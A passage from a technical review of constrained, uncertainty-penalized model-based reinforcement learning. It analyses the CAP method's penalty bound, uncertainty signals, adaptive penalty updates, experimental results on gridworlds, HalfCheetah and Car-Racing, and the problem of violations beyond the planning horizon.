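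Ma and colleagues make some slips in their proof. One intermediate line omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and uses two different functions where $V_c$ should appear twice, but the final inequality is correct. They also define the distance through functions with values between −1 and 1, which gives twice the total variation distance, and then treat the two as equal. The bound still holds if costs are never negative, because $V_c$ then varies over a range of $V_{\max}$ rather than $2V_{\max}$. If costs could also be as low as $-c_{\max}$, the penalty would have to double.

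In continuous spaces, total variation is often too strict. If the environment and the model are both deterministic, the distance is 1 whenever the predicted position is wrong, even by a millimetre. Yu and colleagues give an alternative, the Wasserstein distance, which in this case is the distance between the predicted and actual states. Using it requires the value function to change only gradually with the state, which they consider generally impossible to verify in their setting. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard may well violate this requirement, since moving the robot by a millimetre can change whether it incurs a cost.

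### The guarantee for a finite number of states

The bound is useful only if the planner can compute a $u$ that is large enough. Ma and colleagues do this for problems with a finite set of states $\mathcal S$ and actions $\mathcal A$, where the model can simply be the observed frequency of each outcome. With $n(s,a)$ recorded visits to a state-action pair, they set

$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{4|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\delta}} .$$

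Their theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that satisfies the penalized constraint in the model is also feasible in the real environment. The planner can therefore choose the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that satisfy the constraint. It finds this policy by solving a linear program whose variables are the discounted frequencies of each state-action pair.

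The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The cost function and the distribution of starting states are known. The penalty covers errors in the predicted transitions only.
- Costs lie between 0 and a known maximum.
- The recorded outcomes of each state-action pair are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The planner satisfies the penalized constraint exactly.

A corollary extends the guarantee to all $K$ episodes of training. Replacing $4|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ in the logarithm with $4K|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ makes all $K$ policies feasible at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof bounds each episode's failure probability by $\delta/K$, and these add up to at most $\delta$. Strictly, it should also account for the visit counts depending on earlier outcomes, but this would only enlarge the logarithm.

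The corollary, like the cost limit itself, covers only expected costs, and it doesn't cover the random policy that collects CAP's first data. If no policy satisfies the penalized constraint, which is likely with realistic amounts of data, the corollary gives the agent no policy to follow.

### How large the penalty is

Take a grid with 64 states and 4 actions, so 256 state-action pairs, and suppose the agent has visited each pair 500 times. Let $\delta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then $V_{\max}=10$ and

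$$u=\sqrt{\frac{64}{8\times500}\ln\frac{4\times64\times4}{0.1}}\approx0.38,\qquad \gamma V_{\max}u\approx3.5 .$$

The penalty at each step is 3.5 times the largest possible cost of a step. Over a whole episode, the discounted penalties add up to about 35, while the real cost can't exceed 10. A limit therefore excludes unsafe policies only if it is below 10, but with the penalty added, no policy can meet such a limit, even one with no real cost.

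The penalty shrinks with the square root of the number of visits:

| Visits per pair | Penalty per step | Total discounted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.5 | 35 |
| 6,000 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 60,000 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 600,000 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

At 600,000 visits per pair, a grid of 64 cells requires about 150 million transitions. Covering 30 training episodes raises the penalty at 500 visits only from 3.5 to 4.0. A sharper standard inequality for the same distance would reduce $u$ from 0.38 to about 0.23, but the resulting penalty of 2.1 would still exceed any cost.

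Spreading the data evenly is unfavourable here, because a policy is penalised only for the state-action pairs it uses. If the same 128,000 transitions all came from four pairs, and a policy could stay among those four, its penalty would be about 0.43 per step. Under the theorem, policies that repeat behaviour common in the data therefore receive smaller penalties.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty can leave the problem without a solution. Their test grid also has 64 states and 4 actions, but it has a discount factor of 0.99 and only 15,000 transitions by the end of training, about 59 per state-action pair. At $\delta=0.1$, the formula gives a $u$ of about 1.1, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1. Their experiments use smaller penalties, which the theorem doesn't cover.

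### The practical substitutes

The practical version adds $\kappa u(s,a)$ to the predicted cost, where $u$ is a signal that should rise with the model's error and $\kappa$ sets its weight. The agent adjusts $\kappa$ during training. Ma and colleagues use a different signal for each type of problem.

On the grid, the penalty is $\kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, which has the same form as the theoretical $u$ and directly measures lack of data. In the worked example, the theorem would require $\kappa\approx8.6$ before multiplication by $\gamma V_{\max}$, but the largest fixed value Ma and colleagues tried on their grid was 0.1.

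For robots with continuous states, visit counts don't work because the robot hardly ever returns to exactly the same state. CAP instead uses MOPO's uncertainty estimate. Each network in an ensemble predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every variable of the next state. CAP combines each network's standard deviations into one number, and $u$ is the largest of these numbers.

For images, CAP uses the latent world model PlaNet and trains five small networks to predict the random part of the next latent state. The variance between their predictions is the uncertainty signal. This variance is tiny, so Ma and colleagues multiply it by a constant to bring it to the scale of the other signal. Their paper gives this constant as 10,000 in the text but 100,000 in the list of settings. Because the units of such a signal are arbitrary, $\kappa$ has to correct for its scale.

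CAP makes a further change when the cost of a step is either 0 or 1. The cost network then outputs a logit, which is positive when the predicted probability of a violation is above 50%. CAP adds the penalty to the logit and counts the step as unsafe, with a cost of 1, if the sum is positive. A penalty of 2 lowers the threshold for an unsafe step from 50% to 12%. The inflated cost of a step can therefore never exceed 1, unlike the penalized cost in the theorem.

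These signals measure different things. Suppose five networks predict how many metres a robot will move. On a familiar slippery floor, they all predict a mean of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.20. On an unfamiliar floor, they predict means of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.02.

| Signal | Slippery, familiar | Dry, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.02 |
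| Largest gap between two means | 0 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation of all predictions pooled | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The largest predicted standard deviation mainly measures noise in the environment. It is ten times larger on the familiar floor, where the model is accurate, than on the unfamiliar one. The expected cost already includes the effect of slipping, so the penalty counts this noise a second time. On the unfamiliar floor, the predicted variance is unreliable and may be almost zero.

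Disagreement between the models' predicted means, which CAP uses as its uncertainty signal for images, measures lack of data. The pooled standard deviation also includes the noise each model predicts, since its square is the average predicted variance plus the variance of the means.

Yu and colleagues intended their signal to capture both kinds of uncertainty, with the ensemble accounting for the lack of data. They state that the signal has no theoretical guarantee. Later summaries sometimes don't separate the two kinds clearly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as typically epistemic and estimated from ensemble disagreement, but MOPO's formula contains only the predicted standard deviations.

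### How well the signals track real error

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six such signals with the true prediction error, using recorded data from two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. In the first test, they trained the models on one policy's data and evaluated them on data from other policies. The second test is closer to what happens when a planner searches a model. They trained policies inside the model without any penalty and selected the five whose return the model overestimated most. They then replayed each predicted step in the simulator to measure the prediction's error.

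The table gives the rank correlation between the signal and the error. It is 1 if the signal ranks all steps in order of their error and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Signal | HalfCheetah, other data | Hopper, other data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap between two means | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
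| Pooled standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The pooled standard deviation did best in all four columns, and its square, the pooled variance, was nearly as good. The last two signals were nearly useless on HalfCheetah. Lu and colleagues suspect they depend too heavily on the exact shape of the predicted distributions.

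On HalfCheetah, all the useful signals became clearly weaker when the policies exploited the model. A safe planner needs the signal most then, because its search favours plans with underestimated costs.

The signal based on predicted noise did almost as well as the others, but both robots are deterministic. Without noise in the environment, the predicted variance can only reflect the network's misfit, so it rises where the model is poor. The test therefore can't show what happens when real noise and lack of data occur in different places, as on the two floors. The test also measures error in the predicted state rather than in the cost, so an error in a joint angle counts in full even if it has no effect on safety.

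Lu and colleagues also tested whether the signals could warn of large errors, which tend to appear as brief spikes, after which the predicted trajectory can return to realistic states. When the worst 10% of errors counted as bad, the pooled standard deviation was higher at a random bad step than at a random ordinary one 90% of the time. For the worst 1%, this rose to 93%, but the average precision was only 0.25, meaning that roughly three out of four alarms were false, averaged over the possible alarm thresholds. A planner that relied on these alarms would reject many plans it could safely use.

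The signals were worse at detecting distance from the data than at detecting error. For the 10% of steps furthest from any recorded step, the same comparison gave 79% instead of 90%. Some predictions far from the data were accurate, and some close to it were wrong. Detecting error better than distance is useful if the aim is to penalize only real errors, but a low signal doesn't show that the agent is close to the recorded data.

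The penalty's weight is also hard to choose. When Lu and colleagues tuned the settings for 12 combinations of robot and dataset, the best weight ranged from 0.21 to 39. Signals that take a maximum over the ensemble grow as networks are added, so a weight tuned for five networks may be too large for ten. A good rank correlation shows only that the signal puts the steps in roughly the right order, but the guarantee requires the penalty to be large enough, at least in total along the policy's predicted trajectory.

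More recently, Frauenknecht and colleagues compared maps of a model's true error and its ensemble disagreement. Both were low near the training data and high elsewhere. The researchers consider disagreement a good indicator of error if the networks have enough capacity. Networks too small to represent the dynamics can all make the same error, which leaves disagreement low where the error is high. *Biased Dreams* found that disagreement can also be misleading in latent world models.

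### Penalizing reward instead of cost

Ma and colleagues cite earlier methods, from as far back as 2017, that also penalize uncertainty to keep an agent out of unsafe regions. Their analysis extends work on offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and can't test its policy before deployment. Two methods that appeared at about the same time in 2020 made the agent pessimistic about places where its model might be wrong.

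MOPO subtracts the penalty from the reward, $\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda u(s,a)$. Here $\lambda$ is a fixed weight on uncertainty, not the Lagrange multiplier. If $u$ is at least as large as the model's error everywhere and $\lambda$ is large enough, the real return $J$ of the policy $\hat\pi$ that MOPO finds satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\ge\max_\pi\big\{J(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big\},\qquad \epsilon_u(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat T}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t u(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

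The policy is therefore at least as good as any alternative, minus a penalty for the model's uncertainty along that alternative's path. The factor of 2 appears because the model may underestimate the alternative's return by $\lambda\epsilon_u$, and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. The policy that collected the data has a small $\epsilon_u$, so MOPO should do about as well as that policy or better.

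Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on tasks that differed from those in the data. From recordings of a running HalfCheetah, it learned to jump while running. Its return on this task was 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode and 2,971 for the same method without a penalty. But the penalty doesn't always help. On a Hopper dataset that mixed data from an expert and a weaker policy, MOPO scored 24 and the unpenalized method scored 56, although the unpenalized scores varied widely between runs. When they replaced the predicted standard deviation with ensemble disagreement, the results were similar on standard tasks and worse on tasks unlike the data.

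*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. It calls a state-action pair known if the total variation distance between the model's next-state distribution and the real one is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$. Any unknown pair sends the agent to an added state, HALT, which it can't leave and where every step earns the lowest possible reward, $-R_{\max}$. Apart from errors in the starting distribution, a policy's value in this pessimistic model exceeds its real value by at most $2\gamma R_{\max}\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.9$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, this bound is 1.8, and values can range from −10 to 10.

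In practice, nobody can compute the true distance, so Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and call a pair unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a tuned threshold. In their plots, the pessimistic value never rose far above the real one. MOReL averaged 64 on a benchmark where MOPO averaged 37, but Lu and colleagues note that MOReL used a later version of the datasets, which had better data. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the original analyses of both methods assume a known reward function, much as CAP's theorem assumes a known cost.

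Some later methods end the predicted trajectory in uncertain regions without the large negative reward. For example, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reward of 0 from then on. Doing the same with costs would be dangerous, because a trajectory that ends early has no further cost, so a planner could make a plan look feasible by steering it into an uncertain region. A cautious version has to assign the highest cost to every remaining step. Frauenknecht and colleagues avoid the problem by treating departure from the well-known region as a failure in itself.

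A reward penalty doesn't guarantee that a plan stays within a cost limit, even if the planner also checks the predicted cost. Suppose the limit is 1 and a robot has three plans. Plan A crosses unfamiliar floor beside a hazard, plan B takes a familiar detour, and plan C crosses unfamiliar floor far from any known hazard. Each plan's uncertainty is the total over the whole plan.

| Plan | Reward | Predicted cost | Uncertainty | Reward − 2 × uncertainty | Cost + uncertainty |
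|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| B | 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 0.5 |

All three plans have a predicted cost below the limit. The planner that penalizes reward picks A, whose real cost could be as high as 1.3 if the uncertainty correctly bounds the error. The planner that penalizes cost rules out A and picks C, whose predicted cost is far enough below the limit to allow for model error.

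No weight on the reward penalty makes the planner choose C, because A and C are equally uncertain and A's penalized reward is always 1 higher. With a weight above 10, the planner switches to the detour B, whose reward is a third lower than C's. This threshold again depends on the scale of the rewards, whereas with the cost penalty the planner chooses C at any scale.

However, the size of the penalty matters more when it applies to cost than when it applies to reward. In the grid with 500 visits to every pair, a reward penalty of 3.5 per step would lower the value of all policies equally, so their ranking would not change, but the same penalty on cost leaves no feasible policy. A loose error bound can therefore still be useful in MOPO, while CAP has to scale it down and give up the guarantee.

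Penalizing cost also does nothing to correct errors in the predicted reward. Plan C may look attractive only because the model overestimates its reward on the unfamiliar floor. The robot would then stay within its cost limit but earn less reward than on the detour. To guard against this, a planner could subtract a second penalty from the reward, with a separate weight because reward and cost have different units.

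## Adjusting the penalty from observed cost

CAP's theorem usually requires a penalty so large that no policy can meet the cost limit. In the practical version, Ma and colleagues therefore adjust the penalty scale κ after every episode, using the cost the agent actually incurred.

### Why a fixed scale fails

If κ is too low, the penalty doesn't cover the model's error, and plans that look feasible exceed the limit when the agent carries them out. A κ that is too high makes nearly every plan that leads to unfamiliar states look infeasible, so the agent repeats what it has already done and never collects the data that would reduce its uncertainty. On HalfCheetah, a fixed κ of 0.1 led to violations in 70 of 100 training episodes, and with a κ of 10 the agent hardly moved.

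A designer can't easily choose a suitable penalty weight κ before training, because the units of the uncertainty signal are arbitrary. The right value can also change during training. Suppose that early on, a signal of 0.5 goes with a cost error of 1, so κ should be 2. With more data, the signal falls to 0.1 and the error to 0.05. The right κ is now 0.5, and a planner still using 2 would add four times the necessary penalty.

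### The update rule

After episode $t$, CAP compares the real cost of its policy with the limit and changes κ in proportion to the difference:

$$\kappa_{t+1}=\max\big\{0,\;\kappa_t+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi_t)-C)\big\}.$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. On the tasks with robots and images, the cost of a single episode replaces the expected cost $J_c(\pi_t)$. κ falls when the cost is below the limit and rises when the cost is above it, which forces the next plans to leave a wider margin wherever the model is uncertain.

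In this example, the limit is 10, the learning rate is 0.01, κ starts at 1, and the costs over four episodes are 30, 18, 9 and 4. The fourth column shows the values the rule gives, and the last two columns show the results of two variants of the rule for the same costs.

| Episode | Cost | Cost − limit | κ, printed rule | κ, proportional term added | κ, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.10 |
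| 2 | 18 | 8 | 1.28 | 1.44 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 9 | −1 | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 4 | −6 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.29 |

Ma and colleagues call their rule proportional-integral control, a standard method for keeping a machine at a set value, but the printed formula has only the integral part. As long as κ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus $\alpha$ times the sum of all past differences between cost and limit. A proportional part would add a multiple of the latest difference. With a multiple of 0.02, κ would jump to 1.60 after the first violation and fall as soon as the cost fell.

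The experiments seem to have used yet another rule. According to the paper's list of settings, Adam, an optimizer normally used to train neural networks, updated κ. Adam averages recent differences between the cost and the limit and rescales them, so a typical step is about as large as the learning rate, however large the differences are. The last column uses Adam's usual settings and a learning rate of 0.1, the one listed for HalfCheetah. There, κ is still rising after two episodes below the limit because the average still includes the earlier violations.

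The printed rule would hardly have worked with that learning rate. On HalfCheetah, random actions incur a cost of about 53 per episode, which is 99 below the limit of 152. After one such episode, the printed rule would lower κ by 9.9 from its starting value of 1, while Adam lowers it by only 0.1.

### Oscillation and PID control

The rule has the same form as the usual update of a Lagrange multiplier, which adds up the differences between cost and limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain why this update tends to oscillate. The multiplier λ rises as long as the cost exceeds the limit, so it peaks when the cost returns to the limit. By then λ is too high and pushes the cost well below the limit. The multiplier then falls until the cost exceeds the limit again. In one of their runs with the four-legged robot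 Doggo, cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

They analyse the problem of minimizing a function $f(x)$ subject to $g(x)=0$. In the simplest case, $x$ is a single number, $g(x)=x-c$ for some constant $c$, and $f$ has a constant curvature $a$. If λ changes at the rate $\alpha g+\beta\dot g$, the constraint error follows

$$\ddot g+(a+\beta)\,\dot g+\alpha g=0 .$$

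This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with $a+\beta$ as the friction. The ordinary update has $\beta=0$ and oscillates whenever $a^2<4\alpha$, for example with $a=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.25$. For those values, setting $\beta=0.8$ adds just enough friction to stop the oscillation. The solution is still $g=0$, so the extra term changes only the path towards it. In the formula for λ, $\beta$ is the coefficient of the proportional term.

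Stooke and colleagues also add a derivative term, which depends on how fast the cost is changing and can raise λ before the cost reaches the limit. The three terms together make a PID controller. In the OmniSafe library, the update is roughly

$$I_t=\max\{0,\,I_{t-1}+K_I e_t\},\qquad \lambda_t=\max\{0,\;K_P e_t+I_t+K_D\,d_t\}.$$

Here $e_t$ is the average episode cost minus the limit, and $d_t$ is the recent rise in cost, or zero if the cost has fallen. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. The code also smooths $e_t$ in the proportional term and the cost behind $d_t$, because individual episodes vary. (The formula in the library's documentation adds all three terms to the previous λ. That would turn the proportional term into a second integral, but the code doesn't do this.)

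On the Doggo task, PID control damped the oscillation and greatly reduced violations. Stooke and colleagues report the best results on Safety Gym at the time. They write their equations for an idealized problem and leave a rigorous analysis of the new terms to later work.

CAP should suffer less from this kind of delay, because its planner applies a new κ to the next plan, whereas a model-free method changes its policy gradually and needs many updates before a new λ has its full effect. The printed rule can still overshoot if the learning rate is too high. Suppose raising κ by 1 lowers the episode cost by 50, and the cost is 10 above the limit. With $\alpha=0.01$, each update halves the excess. With $\alpha=0.03$, the excess goes from 10 to −5 to 2.5. With $\alpha=0.05$, it goes from 10 to −15 to 22.5, and the swings keep growing until κ reaches zero. Nobody knows in advance how much a change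 in κ will change the cost, and the effect shifts as the model improves.

### What λ and κ change in the planner

λ and κ both depend on observed cost, but they affect planning differently. λ is the weight on cost in the objective, so raising it penalizes all predicted cost more, even where the model is accurate. Raising κ tightens the constraint only in proportion to the model's uncertainty. Suppose the cost limit is 10 and a robot has three plans. One planner maximizes reward − λ × cost. The other maximizes reward among the plans whose cost + κ × uncertainty is at most 10.

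| Plan | Reward | Predicted cost | Uncertainty | Chosen with λ | Chosen with κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 0 | below 0.25 | never |
| B | 9 | 8 | 4 | 0.25 to 1.5 | up to 0.5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 1 | above 1.5 | 0.5 to 4 |

Plan A certainly exceeds the limit. The planner with κ rejects it without any adjustment to κ, while the planner with λ chooses it until λ is high enough. Plan B may or may not exceed the limit. If its real cost turns out to be 13, the updates raise κ and λ until both planners switch to C. If κ rises above 4, no plan is feasible, and CAP's constrained cross-entropy search falls back on the plans with the lowest penalized cost. The planner with λ can always choose a plan, but that plan may exceed the limit, even in the model.

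Like any penalty subtracted from reward, λ also has to match the scale of the rewards, while κ doesn't. However, the update of λ is better justified. The difference between cost and limit is the slope of the Lagrangian with respect to λ, so adding it to λ is a gradient step on a standard optimization problem, whereas the same formula for κ is only a plausible feedback rule.

κ is easy to confuse with a Lagrange multiplier. OmniSafe's version of CAP stores κ as a Lagrange multiplier and updates it from the mean episode cost, but its planner uses κ correctly, multiplying it by the uncertainty, adding the result to the predicted cost and then checking the total against the limit. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues list CAP among the methods that merge the objective and the penalties into a single score, although its planner keeps reward and penalized cost separate.

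### A cost limit of zero

On Car-Racing, the limit is 0 and the cost can't be negative, so cost minus limit is never negative and the rule can raise κ but never lower it. An episode without a skid leaves κ unchanged, so the increase from an early episode with many skids is permanent. Using Adam doesn't help, because the average of these differences can't be negative either.

Ma and colleagues start κ at 0.1 on this task and use a learning rate of 0.01. A car that drives at random has a cost of about 159 per episode, so one episode would raise κ to about 1.7 under the printed rule. With Adam, each step is instead about as large as the learning rate, so κ would probably end at 2 or less after 200 episodes. The low start and small steps keep the penalty moderate in this experiment, but in a longer one κ would keep growing with every skid. A small positive limit in the update, such as 0.5 skids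 per episode, would let κ fall again after episodes without skids.

The paper also leaves κ out of the printed penalty formula for this kind of yes-or-no cost. If the experiments had used that formula, changing κ would have had no effect. Runs with different fixed values of κ gave very different results, so the code must have included κ.

### Results on random gridworlds

The first experiment used 100 random 8-by-8 grids. The agent could move in four directions, but 20% of its moves went in a random direction. Each cell had its own random probabilities of producing a reward and a cost, 25% on average. The cost limit was 0.1, which must refer to the average cost per step. In each of 30 rounds, the agent collected 500 transitions with its current policy, updated the model and computed a new policy by linear programming. κ started at 10, and the agent halved it until the first problem had a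 solution.

| κ | Return | Cost (limit 0.1) | Violating policies out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.494 | 0.098 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.089 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.468 | 0.091 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.468 | 0.094 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.097 | 10.2 |

Adaptive κ had no violations in any of the 100 grids. It earned almost as much reward as planning without a penalty, where a third of the policies violated the limit. Every fixed penalty led to more violations and less reward than adaptive κ. With κ fixed at 0.01, the number of violations had a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 8, so the violations were concentrated in some of the grids. Ma and colleagues conclude that any single value of κ is too low for some grids and too high for others.

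The count of zero probably leaves out the first policy. Ma and colleagues say that CAP earned more on average in the first round than the best feasible policy, and that it may have violated the constraint then. No feasible policy can earn more than the best one, so at least some of these first policies must have been infeasible.

The feedback was also better than a real agent would get. Ma and colleagues say they estimate cost from a single episode in the larger environments because they can't compute the expected cost exactly there. This implies that they did compute it exactly on the grids, which requires the true transition probabilities. They present the result as confirming their theorem, but the theorem doesn't cover a κ that changes with observed cost.

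### Results on HalfCheetah and Car-Racing

The larger experiments compared adaptive κ with four fixed values and with CEM that ignores the constraint. A κ of 0 gives constrained CEM without a penalty. Because HalfCheetah ran for 100 episodes and Car-Racing for 200, the table gives the share of training episodes that violated the limit. Return and cost are averages over the last ten episodes.

| Planner | HalfCheetah return | Cost (limit 152) | Violating | Car-Racing return | Cost (limit 0) | Violating |
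|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive κ | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7% | 21.7 | 0.4 | 47% |
| κ = 10 | −37 | 5 | 0% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 26% |
| κ = 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0% | 6.2 | 0.4 | 15% |
| κ = 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70% | 35.4 | 2.3 | 75% |
| κ = 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80% | 26.9 | 9.3 | 92% |
| Unconstrained CEM | 2,331 | 344 | 79% | 40.3 | 202.1 | 97% |

On HalfCheetah, constrained selection alone cut the cost from 344 to 198 but did not reduce the share of episodes that violated the cost limit. The planner chose plans that stayed within the limit in the model but exceeded it in the actual environment. A large enough penalty removed nearly all of these violations.

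Adaptive κ started at 1 and earned a third more reward than a fixed κ of 1, but with one or two more violating episodes. The fixed values tested were a factor of ten apart, so a value between 0.1 and 1 might have done as well. Finding it would take more training runs, though, and the run with 0.1 alone had 70 violating episodes. The update rule's main benefit is avoiding this search.

FOCOPS, the strongest model-free competitor, reached a final return of 1,591, higher than CAP's, but its cost exceeded the limit. On this task, return and cost both mainly measure speed, and the return is about ten times the cost for both methods. A runner exactly at the limit would therefore get a return of about 1,520, and FOCOPS got more only because it ran faster than allowed. It violated the limit in 20% of its 1,000 episodes, compared with 1.7% for CAP.

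Car-Racing was much harder, because the car can hardly learn where its wheels lose grip without skidding. CAP skidded in 47% of episodes overall, but its final cost of 0.4 means that it skidded in at most 40% of the last ones. FOCOPS violated the limit in 86% of its first 200 episodes and in 58% of all 1,000, and finished with a similar return to CAP's, 23.4.

The runs with κ fixed at 1 and 10 had fewer violations than CAP, but their cars barely raced. Ma and colleagues claim the lowest violation rate for CAP only among the planners that learned to drive. This excludes the run with κ = 1, whose return of 6.2 was not far above the 3.9 from random actions. The run with κ = 10 had 52 violating episodes, compared with 30 for κ = 1. With so few runs, this difference may be due to chance, but a larger penalty evidently doesn't always produce fewer violations.

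CAP's averages all fit three runs per task. In that case, the 1.7% on HalfCheetah comes from five violating episodes in 300.

### When observed cost misleads the update

The update can raise κ above its starting value only after a violation, which is too late for an agent that must not fail even once. If the right κ is 2, the current κ is 1 and each episode's cost exceeds the limit by 20, the printed rule with $\alpha=0.01$ takes five violating episodes to reach 2.

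A low cost can also have causes unrelated to the model's accuracy. Early in HalfCheetah training, the runner is still slow, so its cost is far below the limit and κ falls. The penalty is then weakest just as the runner starts to approach the limit, when the model has not yet been trained on fast running. CAP had few violations in this phase. A weak penalty may lead to more violations in tasks with sudden accidents, because the cost doesn't rise gradually before them.

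The cost of one episode is also a noisy estimate of the expected cost. Suppose an accident costs 1,000 and happens in one episode out of 100, so the expected cost equals the limit of 10. With $\alpha=0.01$, every episode without an accident lowers κ by 0.1. If κ starts at 1, it reaches 0 after ten such episodes and stays there until an accident raises it to 9.9. It then takes 99 episodes without an accident to return to 0. For most of this time, κ is much too low or much too high. Averaging over several episodes, as OmniSafe does, smooths these jumps but also delays the response to a real increase in cost.

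A single value of κ also cannot correct an error confined to one place. Suppose a robot's model underestimates the cost of driving on a ramp and is accurate everywhere else. Each accident on the ramp raises κ for the whole environment, so the robot also starts to avoid harmless floors that it doesn't know well. If the networks agree about the ramp, their disagreement there is close to zero, and no value of κ will keep the robot off it. The accidents then continue to raise κ until the penalty rules out nearly everything except the ramp.

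The rule also works only if a larger penalty lowers the real cost. In a collision-avoidance task in *Learning from World Feedback*, planners that penalized the dynamics model's uncertainty collided in 34% of runs, against 26% without the penalty. If each figure comes from 200 runs, the number used in the study's main comparison, the difference could be due to chance. But if the effect is real, CAP's rule would make things worse on such a task, because each collision would raise κ and a higher κ would cause more collisions. The study replaces the model's uncertainty with measurements from the environment, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and the time until a collision.

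### Later adaptive schemes

CAP adjusts one number to handle two problems, a policy that takes known risks and a model that is wrong. *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kolling, De Jesus et al., 2026) presents MUARL, which uses two adaptive Lagrange multipliers, one that penalizes predicted cost and one that penalizes model uncertainty. The planner can therefore become more cautious about unfamiliar states without also increasing the penalty for risks that the model predicts well. SafeDreamer, another agent with a world model, also plans with a multiplier, but only on cost.

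MUARL gets its uncertainty from evidential deep learning instead of an ensemble. A single network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible predictions, and these parameters give separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in one evaluation. In a navigation task with a simulated car, this method detected unfamiliar situations markedly better than an ensemble did. The planner draws many action sequences and averages them, giving more weight to those that score better. On Safety Gymnasium, MUARL stayed within the limit more often and had a lower total cost than the model-free and model-based methods that Kolling and colleagues compared it with, and its reward was competitive.

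Both multipliers weight penalties in the planner's score, as λ does, so a high enough predicted reward can outweigh those penalties. CAP prevents this as long as it finds enough feasible plans. MUARL's second multiplier also needs its own threshold for acceptable uncertainty, whose units are as arbitrary as those of κ.

SPOWL, the method in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), adjusts the threshold that a plan has to meet rather than the predicted cost. It sets this threshold with a cost value function, a learned estimate of the total future cost from a given state, and allows more risk as the agent learns. Because the estimate varies by state, the threshold can in principle be stricter near a hazard than elsewhere, which isn't possible with a single κ. The paper reports almost no violations on a range of continuous control tasks. But because the threshold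 depends on a learned estimate, the planner will accept plans it should reject wherever that estimate is too low.

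## Violations beyond the planning horizon: cost critics, policies trained in the model and fallback plans

A planner with an accurate model can still cause an accident if the accident happens after the last step it plans. Worst-case checks and uncertainty penalties don't help, because they only correct the predicted cost of the planned steps.

Suppose a car drives at its top speed of 20 metres per second towards an obstacle that blocks the road. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. Its planner picks an action every 0.1 seconds and plans 8 steps ahead, the horizon that Liu and colleagues used. The car covers at most 16 metres in that time, so every plan looks safe while the obstacle is further away than that. But the car can no longer stop in time once it is closer than 40 metres, so when a plan first looks unsafe, the collision has already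 been unavoidable for 1.2 seconds.

The table gives the same calculation for three top speeds. The values in the last column hold if the car brakes fully as soon as the obstacle comes within the planning horizon.

| Top speed | Stopping distance | Steps needed to stop | Distance covered in 8 steps | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 20 | 8 m | 4.5 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 40 | 16 m | 15.5 m/s |
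| 30 m/s | 90 m | 60 | 24 m | 25.7 m/s |

A planner that maximizes reward would brake even later, because a plan only has to avoid contact until its last step. At 20 m/s and 15.9 metres from the obstacle, a plan that brakes at a tenth of full force passes the check.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if it isn't itself a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. A planner with a perfect model could avoid such states by looking far enough ahead, in this case about 40 steps. But with a learned model, errors compound. In the earlier example with a growth factor of 1.1, the worst-case error was 11 centimetres after 8 steps and would be 4.4 metres after 40.

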